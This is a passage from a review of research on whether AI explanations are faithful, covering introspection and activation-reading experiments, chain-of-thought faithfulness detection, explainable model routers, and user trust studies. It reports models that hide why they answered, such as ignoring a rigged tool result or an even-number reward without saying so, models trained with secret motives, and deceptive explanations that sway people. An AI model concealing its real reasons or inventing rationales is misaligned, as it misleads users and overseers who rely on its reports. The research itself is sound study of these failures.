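The same model can also give faithful explanations. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), its written reasoning on a problem requiring the square root of 0.64 matched its internal features, including those for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When the model needed the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning reported a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led there. The missing trace is weaker evidence than the addition graph, because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

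### Whether models can report their own activations

A model's explanations of its own answers predict its behaviour slightly better than explanations by other models do, but this does not show that the explanations draw on the model's activations. Lindsey (2026) tested that more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by inserting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

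To insert the concept of bread, for example, Lindsey records the model's activations when it is asked about bread and subtracts its average activations for other words. Lindsey tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into it, then adds the bread pattern to its activations and asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The model succeeds only if it reports the injection before it mentions bread, because otherwise it might infer the injection from what it has already written.

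Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. The production models gave essentially no false alarms (none in 100 trials without an injection), although some variants trained to avoid refusals gave many. Injections also did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions. Even in successful trials, the model may have invented some of what it wrote. For example, after an injection derived from all-caps text, Opus 4.1 correctly reported something like shouting, but its remark that the thought was "overly intense" may have been embellishment.

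Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking for a rationale. The model read a sentence and was asked to name a word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model more often claimed it had meant to say the word and gave a reason. Its activations evidently affected whether it accepted the word as its own, but the reason it gave was made up.

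Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main test on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives each rate at the layer where it was highest, excluding garbled answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Reported an injection and named the concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

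When Qwen named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying it, and then guess. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices.

Some of the detections may also reflect a tendency to say yes. At one setting, injections led Qwen to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The researchers still consider the effect real because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims. There were no false alarms in 30 trials, but a model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% could get that result by chance.

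Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found that models detected injected concepts at moderate rates with no false alarms. They traced the ability largely to the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Developers may also be able to teach it. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a small model was trained to report injected concepts and then correctly named "volcano", which was not among its training examples.

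None of these experiments shows that a model can report why it refused a loan. An injected concept is an abnormal disturbance, and the models seem better at detecting a disturbance than at identifying it. A 48-month term that counts against an applicant is an ordinary part of the calculation, so there might be nothing unusual to detect.

### Turning activations into text

Researchers can also bypass the model's own account and translate its activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to do this. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, using this score:

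fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect copy scores 1, and the systems built for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have believed that the figure came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for an answer ending in 91 were already active when the model read the problem, and they outweighed the features for the tool's 92.

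Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 instructions that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made the model much more likely to choose an odd number, which is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur on Anthropic's public service.

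Researchers can also test descriptions of a model's activations by planting a hidden fact in the model and checking whether the descriptions reveal it. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor examined a model trained to have a secret motive. It found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of how their activations differed from those of the original models revealed the word in most cases.

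### Plausible descriptions that are wrong

Like a rationale, a description of an activation can be plausible but false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the systems' descriptions contradicted the model's input text or had no support in it. In one text, the singer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained three other names.

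Yet the descriptions were informative enough that another language model, given only a description, could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained new systems with the same method, better reconstruction came with more unsupported claims and worse writing. A claim without support in the text can still be true of the activation, since the activation may encode a planned word that has not appeared yet. This means that claims about unstated reasoning, which are the most interesting, are also the hardest to check.

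Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a bank's reference number identifies an application without explaining why it was refused. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the difference between identifying and explaining on one released system, using the half that rebuilds activations to choose between descriptions. It chose the correct description over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It chose the correct description over a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points.

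A model that describes another model's activations may also draw on its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model that saw only the original text answered 64% correctly on average, the same as a version trained to read activations. When the model reading the activations had knowledge that the model under study lacked, it often used that knowledge to answer. A description of a lender's model could similarly contain the describing model's own assessment of the application.

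The most relevant test for rationales is whether descriptions reveal causes. *Would this change your answer?* gave a predictor three tools for reading a model's activations, including natural language autoencoders, and asked it whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A description might therefore mention the 48-month term and the refusal without revealing whether the term caused the refusal.

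### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from activations

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used activations to judge whether a chain of thought is faithful. Their method, published in October 2026, has three steps:

1. For each layer, they estimate how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, which determines the model's words. This lets them translate an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce.
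2. They compare faithful and unfaithful chains of thought about the same question and find the words that best mark the difference. Words associated with faithful reasoning included "provided", "statement" and "assess".
3. For a new chain of thought, they track how strongly the activations match those words across the layers and from beginning to end. A simple classifier then labels it faithful or unfaithful.

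The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful cases that the classifier labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. With activations from a small Qwen model, the method scored 0.85 on a set of cue tests, 0.64 on biomedical questions, and 0.75 on average across five datasets. A small language model that judged only the written text averaged about 0.58. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the researchers report its best-scoring configuration and a larger judge might have done better.

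A more basic problem is that the activations usually come from a different model than the one that wrote the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues fed finished chains of thought into two small models and recorded those models' activations. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the chain of thought, the activations show how a small Qwen or Llama model processes the text, but they are not direct evidence of how GPT-4o-mini reached its answer.

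The labels have limits too. In the cue tests, a chain of thought counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint, which a careful reader could check without looking at the model's activations. In the other four datasets, experts judged faithfulness, and although they agreed closely, they could still be wrong about what happened inside the model. Wang and colleagues advise treating the traces as diagnostic tools, not as ground truth. If a bank ran its refusal letters through such a detector, a low score could justify investigating a letter but would not identify the real reason for the refusal.

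## Explanations of routing decisions

A router can be far easier to explain than a language model. If its designers build it from quantities with ordinary names, nobody has to recover its reasons from activations, because the router can save the few numbers it compared. Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, in *Doing More with Less*, give a general formula for routers that trade quality against cost. Such a router picks the model with the highest value of

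expected quality − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters.

The formula is simple, but in most routers nobody can tell how the quality estimate was produced. According to *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026), the common designs all pass the request through a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers. A developer can look up the resulting score and still not know why the router rated the request as easy.

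Topaz starts from readable quantities instead, and Okamoto and colleagues argue that its rationales reflect the actual decision because they come from the decision log. That makes Topaz an unusually fair test of natural-language rationales. If a language model misreports a choice when given the real scores, rationales written without such a record deserve even less trust.

### How Topaz chooses a model

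The case study is a customer support system with six tasks, from classifying a ticket to diagnosing a technical fault, and five models that could do each one. Topaz first rates the models and the tasks:

1. It rates every model on eight skills, such as logical reasoning and tool use. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, decides how far each of ten public benchmarks tests each skill. A model's capability in a skill is then a weighted average of its benchmark results, each divided by the best result any of the five models achieved.
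2. Gemini 3 Flash also divides each task's needs among the skills, with weights that add up to 1. It estimates the task's complexity and its quality sensitivity, meaning how much mistakes would matter, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers can change the quality sensitivity.

The match score is then a sum over the skills:

match = sum of R × min(1, C ÷ (k × R))

Here R is the skill's weight in the task, C is the model's capability and k is the task's complexity. The cap at 1 means that a model gains nothing from being better than the task requires. Topaz picks the model with the highest total, which is

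total = q × max(1 − c, 0.01) × match − c × max(1 − q, 0.01) × cost penalty

where q is the task's quality sensitivity and c is the developer's overall sensitivity to cost. The cost penalty runs from 0 for the cheapest model to 1 for the most expensive.

### Which skill put Claude ahead

Technical Diagnosis is the most complex of the six tasks and has a quality sensitivity of 1. When the developer sets cost sensitivity to 0, Topaz chooses Claude Opus 4.5, which has a match score of 0.711, against 0.709 for Gemini 3 Pro. The rationale attributes the choice to Claude's "superior logical reasoning and tool-use capabilities". But Topaz's skill table scores Claude at 0.966 for logical reasoning, below Gemini at 0.988 and GPT-5.2 at 0.974.

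Breaking the match scores down by skill shows where Claude's lead came from. Okamoto and colleagues did not publish this breakdown. Like the other recalculations below, it comes from applying their formulas to their tables, and it reproduces their totals.

| Skill (weight in the task) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning (0.40) | 0.203 | 0.208 |
| Tool use (0.30) | 0.208 | 0.201 |
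| Summarization (0.20) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Instruction following (0.10) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Total match | 0.711 | 0.709 |

Claude scored higher than Gemini on tool use but lower on logic. A generous reader could take the rationale to mean the two skills combined, on which Claude does lead. But most developers would conclude that Claude is better at both, and might then choose it for other reasoning work, where Gemini scores higher. The gap is also less than 0.003, so an accurate summary would have called the two models nearly tied.

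The same sentence is harder to defend for Knowledge Base Search, the other task that went to Claude. Logical reasoning has no weight in that task. The rationale also includes it among "the most complex tasks", although it ranks fourth of the six in complexity.

### When cost changed the choice

At a cost sensitivity of 0.5, Technical Diagnosis moves to Gemini:

- Claude: 0.5 × 0.7114 − 0.005 × 1.000 = 0.351
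- Gemini: 0.5 × 0.7086 − 0.005 × 0.144 = 0.354

Claude still has the better match, so the cost penalty alone explains the switch. That penalty applies only because the formula has a floor of 0.01. Without the floor, a quality sensitivity of 1 would have given cost no weight, and the task would have stayed with Claude.

The published rationale covers Technical Diagnosis and Refund Calculation together. It gives two reasons for choosing Gemini: "the strongest alignment" with critical skills such as logical reasoning and mathematical precision, and a much better ratio of cost to performance than Claude's. Both reasons hold for Refund Calculation, where Gemini has the highest match. Only the second holds for Technical Diagnosis, where mathematics has no weight and Topaz accepted a slightly worse match to save money. The developer reads that Gemini was both better and cheaper, even though Topaz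 is supposed to make such tradeoffs visible. In the main text of their paper, Okamoto and colleagues describe the switch more accurately, as comparable skills at less than half the cost.

At the highest cost sensitivity, the rationale correctly identifies one such sacrifice, the weaker mathematical reasoning that comes with routing Refund Calculation to the cheap Mistral Small 3.1. But it also describes Mistral's writing as sufficient, in a sentence that names Response Drafting as an example. On that task, Mistral gets less than half of the available credit for writing, and the total match falls from 0.661 with Gemini to 0.545. The rationale leaves out this loss, which would matter to a developer worried about poor replies to customers.

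### The adjustment behind the scores

The contest between Claude and Gemini depends heavily on a number that none of the published rationales mentions. Before it computes a match, Topaz multiplies every capability score by 0.2. Okamoto and colleagues explain in an appendix that benchmarks test much harder problems than everyday tasks pose, so without an adjustment most models would reach the cap on most tasks. They tried nine values and chose 0.2 by hand. These are the match scores for Technical Diagnosis under some of the values they tried:

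| Factor | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.407 | 0.409 | Gemini |
| 0.2 (used) | 0.711 | 0.709 | Claude |
| 0.3 | 0.905 | 0.912 | Gemini |
| 1 (no adjustment) | 1.000 | 1.000 | All five models tie |

With a factor of 0.1, summarization begins to affect the result, and Gemini is better at it. With 0.3, both models reach the cap on tool use, so Claude loses its advantage. With no adjustment, all five models score 1, and the cheapest is chosen as soon as cost has any weight. A complete explanation of why Claude was chosen would have to include the factor.

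Okamoto and colleagues say they chose the smallest value that separated the models meaningfully without letting more than one model per task reach 1. Their results do not fit that rule. At 0.2, all five models score 1 on both Ticket Classification and Escalation Summary, while at 0.1 no model reaches 1 on any task. Whether 0.1 separates the models "meaningfully" is a matter of judgement, but with 0.1, Technical Diagnosis would have gone to Gemini from the start.

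Few readers would guess that the formula also drops a skill's weight when a model falls short of the cap. R cancels out, and the skill contributes C ÷ k. In Technical Diagnosis, logical reasoning has a weight of 0.40 and tool use has 0.30, but below the cap, one point of capability in either adds the same amount to the score. In an ordinary weighted average with the same weights, Gemini would lead by 0.979 to 0.973. So even a developer who saw in the task profile that logic was the most important skill could misjudge why Claude had won.

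The log is still accurate, because Topaz did compare 0.711 with 0.709. But it records the outcome of several judgements, including a language model's opinion of what each task needs, and a short rationale makes that outcome sound like a fact about the models.

### A faithful reason that may be wrong

The prices in the case study raise a different problem. Okamoto and colleagues list these prices per million tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge:

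| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | $0.10 | $0.30 |

Since Claude is the most expensive model and Mistral the cheapest, Gemini's cost penalty should be between 0.39 and 0.47 for any mix of input and output. The published penalties for Gemini are between 0.137 and 0.154. The router would produce these values if it had used Claude prices about three times those listed.

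At the listed prices, two assignments in the main case study would change. At a cost sensitivity of 0.5, Knowledge Base Search would go to Mistral, whose total would be 0.225 against Gemini's 0.165. At 1.0, Technical Diagnosis would also go to Mistral.

Topaz also has a second mode that looks for the best overall quality within a fixed budget. With a budget of $50 per thousand runs, it did not use Claude, and its rationale was that Claude would have exceeded the budget. But at the listed prices, giving Technical Diagnosis to Claude and keeping the other assignments would have cost $48.54. At three times Claude's listed price, it would have cost $93.54, which fits the paper's remark that this combination uses practically all of a $100 budget.

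If the router did use the higher price, the rationale about the overrun was faithful, because it reported the router's actual reason, even though that reason was mistaken. The published numbers made it possible to find the mismatch. This is a good argument for giving developers the log, since the prose alone would have given them no reason to suspect anything.

### Why the log did not keep the prose accurate

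The instructions for the language model that writes Topaz's rationales partly explain the errors. It must describe the intuition behind the decision in three or four sentences, without formulas, variables or raw numbers. It must also state which skills were most relevant and how the chosen model excels at them. But the log, as Okamoto and colleagues describe it, contains each model's total match score and not the contribution of each skill, so the language model would have to guess which skill decided the choice.

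The instructions include an example answer, in which a complex task goes to a more expensive model because that model is strong at a skill the task requires. The rationale for choosing Claude follows this example closely. The reasoning is sensible for routing in general, but here the rationale cited a skill on which Claude was behind.

Van den Bulck and colleagues found that language models make similar errors even when the record contains the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, their most reliable model on a feature's direction, still misstated its rank of importance about 8% of the time. GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed the facts to fit the decision. It told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a fluent credit-risk report in which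 three of the four checkable claims reversed the evidence. The borrower's age, income and loan purpose had all lowered the estimated risk, but the report gave them as reasons for a high one. This single example doesn't establish how often such reversals occur.

Software can catch some of these errors. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts every claim about a feature's rank, direction or value from the text, compares it with the original table, and sends mismatches back for correction. Applied to Topaz, such a check could have flagged "superior logical reasoning" with access to the skill table. It would not have flagged the omitted factor of 0.2, because it checks only claims that appear in the text.

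Okamoto and colleagues report a case study but no user test. It remains unknown whether developers would notice these errors, or whether they would route tasks better with the prose than with the table of scores.

### Routing only on readable concepts

Another approach is to make the router's inputs readable instead of generating a prose rationale. This is close to Rudin's advice to use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. *Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) presents a router for software questions. One small network predicts a set of concepts from the request: the type of task, subject area, programming language, human language, code libraries and complexity. Another network uses only those concepts to predict which of 16 models will answer correctly. The concepts serve as the rationale, and users can edit them to see how the choice changes.

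The second network receives information about the request only through the concepts. The researchers also trained the two networks separately, using correct concept labels for the second one, so it could not learn to use extra information encoded in the first network's predictions.

Making the router readable reduced accuracy only slightly. On 38,685 coding and computer science problems, one version of Routesplain scored 8.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1 at 39% lower cost. It matched the strongest opaque router at most cost-sensitivity settings, though the opaque router did significantly better at three and Routesplain at one.

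Štorek and colleagues then tested the concepts by removing one group and retraining the router, and separately by replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones. With cost ignored, the unaltered router scored 62.27%.

| Concepts | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | 62.27% | 62.30% |
| Libraries | 61.69% | 62.26% |
| Programming language | 60.43% | 62.27% |
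| Complexity | 61.45% | 66.32% |

Removing the type of task made no difference, probably because the other concepts carry much the same information. A rationale that lists "code repair" is accurate about what the router received, but that concept may not have affected the choice. The list does not rank its items, so a developer who wants to know which one mattered has to change them one at a time.

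The researchers did this for programming languages. They created 1,000 imaginary requests for each of five pairs of languages and changed only the language, for example from PHP to Rust. The probability of choosing one of the three best models for the new language rose by an average of 37 percentage points. Changing the concept to PHP shifted choices towards Llama models, which had solved more than 93% of the PHP problems. This is direct evidence that the language concept influences the choice, which reading rationales could not provide. However, the experiment tests only the second network, because the imaginary requests consisted of concepts, with no text for the first network to process.

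### What "complexity" conceals

Complexity is the least transparent of Routesplain's concepts. Štorek and colleagues define it as the share of the 16 models that failed on the problem, with separate figures for reasoning models and for the others, but it sounds like a property of the request, such as its length or the number of steps it needs. "Highly complex" in a rationale therefore means that the router predicts many models will get the request wrong. This is close to restating the decision, since the router's job is to predict which models will fail.

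The definition also inflates the gain from correct labels. If every reasoning model solved a problem and every other model failed, the correct labels would be 0 for one group and 1 for the other, which would reveal exactly which group the router should choose. Part of the four-point gain therefore comes from giving the router some of the answers.

The researchers looked for a more independent measure. For code generation, they tried standard ones such as the number of lines and branches in a program, but these did not improve the router. They suggest that the difficulty comes from combining complicated library functions, which these measures miss.

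Routesplain also does not explain why its first network rated a request as complex. That network works from the same kind of unreadable numbers as other routers. Suppose it had learned to rate requests in broken English as simple, and the router sent them to weaker models. The rationale "low complexity" would be faithful to the second stage but hide the influence of grammar, much as "credit score too low" may have done for the dental hygienist. Nobody has reported such a bias in Routesplain, but users could not detect one from its concepts alone.

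Other designs are opaque at a different step. *LLMRank* (2025) extracts readable features from the request and has a neural network rank the models. It achieves about 89% of what a router that always chose the best model would, but a list of its features does not show how the network combined them. *Routing Without Embeddings* replaces the neural encoder with regular expressions, which are exact patterns of characters to look for in the text. Anyone can check whether a pattern occurs in a request, so the first step is easier to audit than Routesplain's, though a match may not be a reason that a person would recognise.

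### Routing inside a single model

Some language models, called mixture-of-experts models, contain their own routers. Each layer has many small networks called experts, and the router sends each token to only a few of them. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b, for instance, has 32 experts per layer and uses four for each token. Varangot-Reille and colleagues distinguish this from routing between models because the experts and the internal router are trained together and the router does not consider prices or budgets.

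Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that experts, despite their name, don't each specialise in one subject, so it would be too simple to say that the "medical expert" handled a question about medicine. For each expert, they took the 20 internal features that best predicted its use and grouped them by topic. Experts in the layer they examined in gpt-oss-20b averaged 11.3 groups, compared with one for an expert devoted to a single subject and about 17 for randomly chosen features. One expert responded both to certain commands in the programming language C and to herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere.

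They then tried to describe the experts accurately:

1. They identified the 45 features that did most to get each expert selected.
2. For each feature, they collected passages where the feature was active and the router chose the expert, and others where the feature was active and the router did not.
3. A language model compared the passages and wrote a description of when the router uses the expert.

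To test a description, another language model read it and judged whether the expert was active in new passages. Only 15% of these passages were positive cases, so the researchers used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of positive cases that the predictions catch. Always answering yes would score 0.26. The descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B. A method based on lists of frequent words scored 0.30 and 0.34, respectively.

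This is progress on a problem that earlier researchers had failed to solve, but the descriptions are still unreliable. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, the predictions caught 64% of the positive cases, and more than half of the positive predictions were wrong. Adding features improved the descriptions but made them longer. In a small check with 150 examples, two people agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the language model that did the scoring 86% of the time, which supports the scoring method.

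The internal router multiplies a token's activations by a table of learned weights and picks the experts with the highest results, so a developer could log the exact numbers behind each choice. Unlike Topaz's match scores, these numbers have no descriptive labels. RouterInterp describes in words which tokens an expert generally receives, but these descriptions do not establish why the router sent a particular token to that expert.

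### What each design guarantees

| Design | Log | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz | True record of the scores it compared, if the software saves them correctly | No guarantee, because a language model writes it |
| Routesplain | True record of the concepts it used | True as a list of inputs, but silent about where the concepts came from and which one mattered |
| RouterInterp | The router's exact scores are available but unreadable | No guarantee, because the description is an approximation |

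Topaz could guarantee more about its explanations if an ordinary program filled in a fixed template from the log instead of a model writing fluent prose. The result might read: "Technical Diagnosis went to Claude Opus 4.5, with a match of 0.711 against 0.709 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude led on tool use and trailed on logical reasoning. Cost had no weight." The log would have to store each skill's contribution, which is easy because Topaz already computes it. The program could also print the price it used for each model and the factor of 0.2, and rerun the choice with a different factor. A developer would see that the preference for Claude disappears at 0.1 and at 0.3.

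## Experiments on trust in wrong or false explanations

A developer who reads that Topaz chose Claude for its superior logical reasoning may believe this explanation, ignore it or check the scores. Experiments on people could show which reaction is most common, but nearly all of them vary whether the system's answer is right. Researchers attach a persuasive argument to a wrong answer and count how many people accept the answer. Few have held the answer fixed and varied whether the rationale is faithful.

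Many people seem to assume that rationales are faithful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this.

The missing experiment would compare trust in true and false explanations of the same decision. Suppose a bank refuses applicants a 48-month loan because of the repayment period. Researchers tell half the applicants the real reason and tell the other half that their debts were too high. The false explanation can lose trust only if it reads worse than the true one, or if applicants have something to check it against, such as a second rationale, a source, or news of whether the system was right.

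### Deliberately false justifications

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few experiments with deliberately false rationales. The researchers asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. Participants read suggestions in 11 styles. Some gave no reason for the headline, some included the model's own justification, and two included a false justification that the researchers had instructed the model to give. For each suggestion, participants rated statements such as "I trust this assistant" from 1 to 5.

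The ratings averaged close to 4 and did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60). When participants ranked several suggestions side by side, however, they placed the false justifications below the ordinary ones but above a suggestion that gave no reason and merely claimed that the assistant had thought carefully. The ratings are closer to the situation of a loan applicant, who receives one letter and has nothing to rank it against.

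The rankings are weak evidence that people can recognise an unfaithful rationale. Sharma and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that the ordinary justifications reflected the model's reasoning, so those may have been unfaithful too. A model told to invent a reason may also produce an odder one. The model wrote a new headline for each style, so participants may partly have been ranking the headlines. The ratings are also inconclusive, because the test compared all 11 styles at once and could have missed a modest loss of trust in the false ones.

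### Reasoning with planted flaws

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger experiment that varied the rationale more carefully. Each of 800 people saw a picture and description of one moral situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers began with reasoning that a language model and two people had checked for errors. To create flawed versions, they removed a crucial step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They varied the verdict separately, so that right and wrong verdicts both appeared with sound and flawed reasoning.

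| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust fell when the reasoning was visibly bad, so people do care what a rationale contains. But when a step was missing, only 39% of participants reported an error, and some of them were probably guessing, because 15.5% also reported an error in reasoning that had none. People may notice even less outside the experiment, because Park and colleagues asked about errors before they asked about agreement and trust, which gave participants a reason to look for errors.

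Participants who missed a planted flaw in the reasoning rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 from those who read sound reasoning. Participants who reported the flaw averaged 1.99. Noticing the flaw may have lowered their trust, but people who already disliked the verdict may also have been more likely to search the reasoning for mistakes.

Adding confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the share of participants who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%, but average trust stayed at 2.70. Measuring trust alone would have missed this effect.

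Planted flaws differ from unfaithfulness. A model can write sound reasoning that played no part in its decision, and a muddled rationale can accurately describe a muddled calculation. Of the planted flaws, missing steps most resemble the failures in cue tests, where a rationale omits the professor's opinion that changed the answer. But Park and colleagues' participants could check the reasoning against the picture and the description. The dental hygienist would find an omission harder to spot, because a letter that cites a low credit score looks complete.

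### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Other researchers have studied how much people trust a wrong answer when it comes with a good explanation, without examining whether the explanation is faithful. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 questions each, on subjects including medicine, business and law. Every question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a Llama model. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose what they had based the rating on.

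Participants cited the explanation about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. When they did, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they cited their own knowledge instead, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

This contrast does not prove that explanations made people worse at judging answers. Participants chose which basis to cite, and those who knew the subject could cite their knowledge, while the others had little to cite except the explanation. There is also no baseline, because nobody saw the answers without explanations. Across all the ratings, participants did trust right answers more than wrong ones, by about 0.37 points.

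On easy questions, participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones, with average ratings of 4.98 and 3.69, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. The same happened in biology, medicine and health, where wrong answers averaged 5.10 and right ones 4.76. People often want advice on these subjects because they cannot check the answers themselves. However, before showing explanations to participants, Fan and colleagues had discarded the ones that sounded least trustworthy.

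In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 participants to each rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, getting about half wrong, and participants could revise their rating. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the researchers showed half the participants only the label, while the others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

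A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation for the wrong label raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour, including a city on the route.

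Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison in advance. The difference is partly expected, because someone who already believes a true headline can change their belief more when a deceptive explanation disputes it than when an honest one confirms it.

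At least one of the trivia items was mislabeled. The researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This mistake does not affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

Participants did use one clue in the explanations, their logical validity. Some of the deceptive reasons were invalid, meaning that they would not have established the label even if true. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less with these reasons than with valid ones, but there was no reliable difference for true headlines. This clue would not help the applicant with the 48-month loan, because high debts are a logical reason to refuse a loan.

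Participants' scores on a short test of reflective thinking did not significantly affect how much the wrong labels or explanations swayed them. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

### What a trust rating leaves out

Sharma and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both relied on participants' own ratings of trust. Such ratings only roughly indicate whether people follow advice, and it is often unclear what people are rating. In Park and colleagues' experiment, trust in the system correlated at 0.82 with agreement with the verdict. Participants were supposed to judge whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements, but many may have been reporting whether they liked this particular judgement. A refused applicant might likewise distrust a faithful letter because of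 the refusal.

General trust in AI only partly predicts who will be misled. Danry and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by wrong labels given without reasons, but trust did not predict how much further a deceptive explanation would sway them.

Even a record of people's decisions can miss some of an explanation's influence. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate the strength of their beliefs from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI response, so they could detect when people became more or less certain without switching to the opposite view. A loan officer whose confidence in an applicant drops from 90% to 55% may still approve the loan, but a minor problem in the next document could then be enough for a refusal.

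### Explanations that argue both ways

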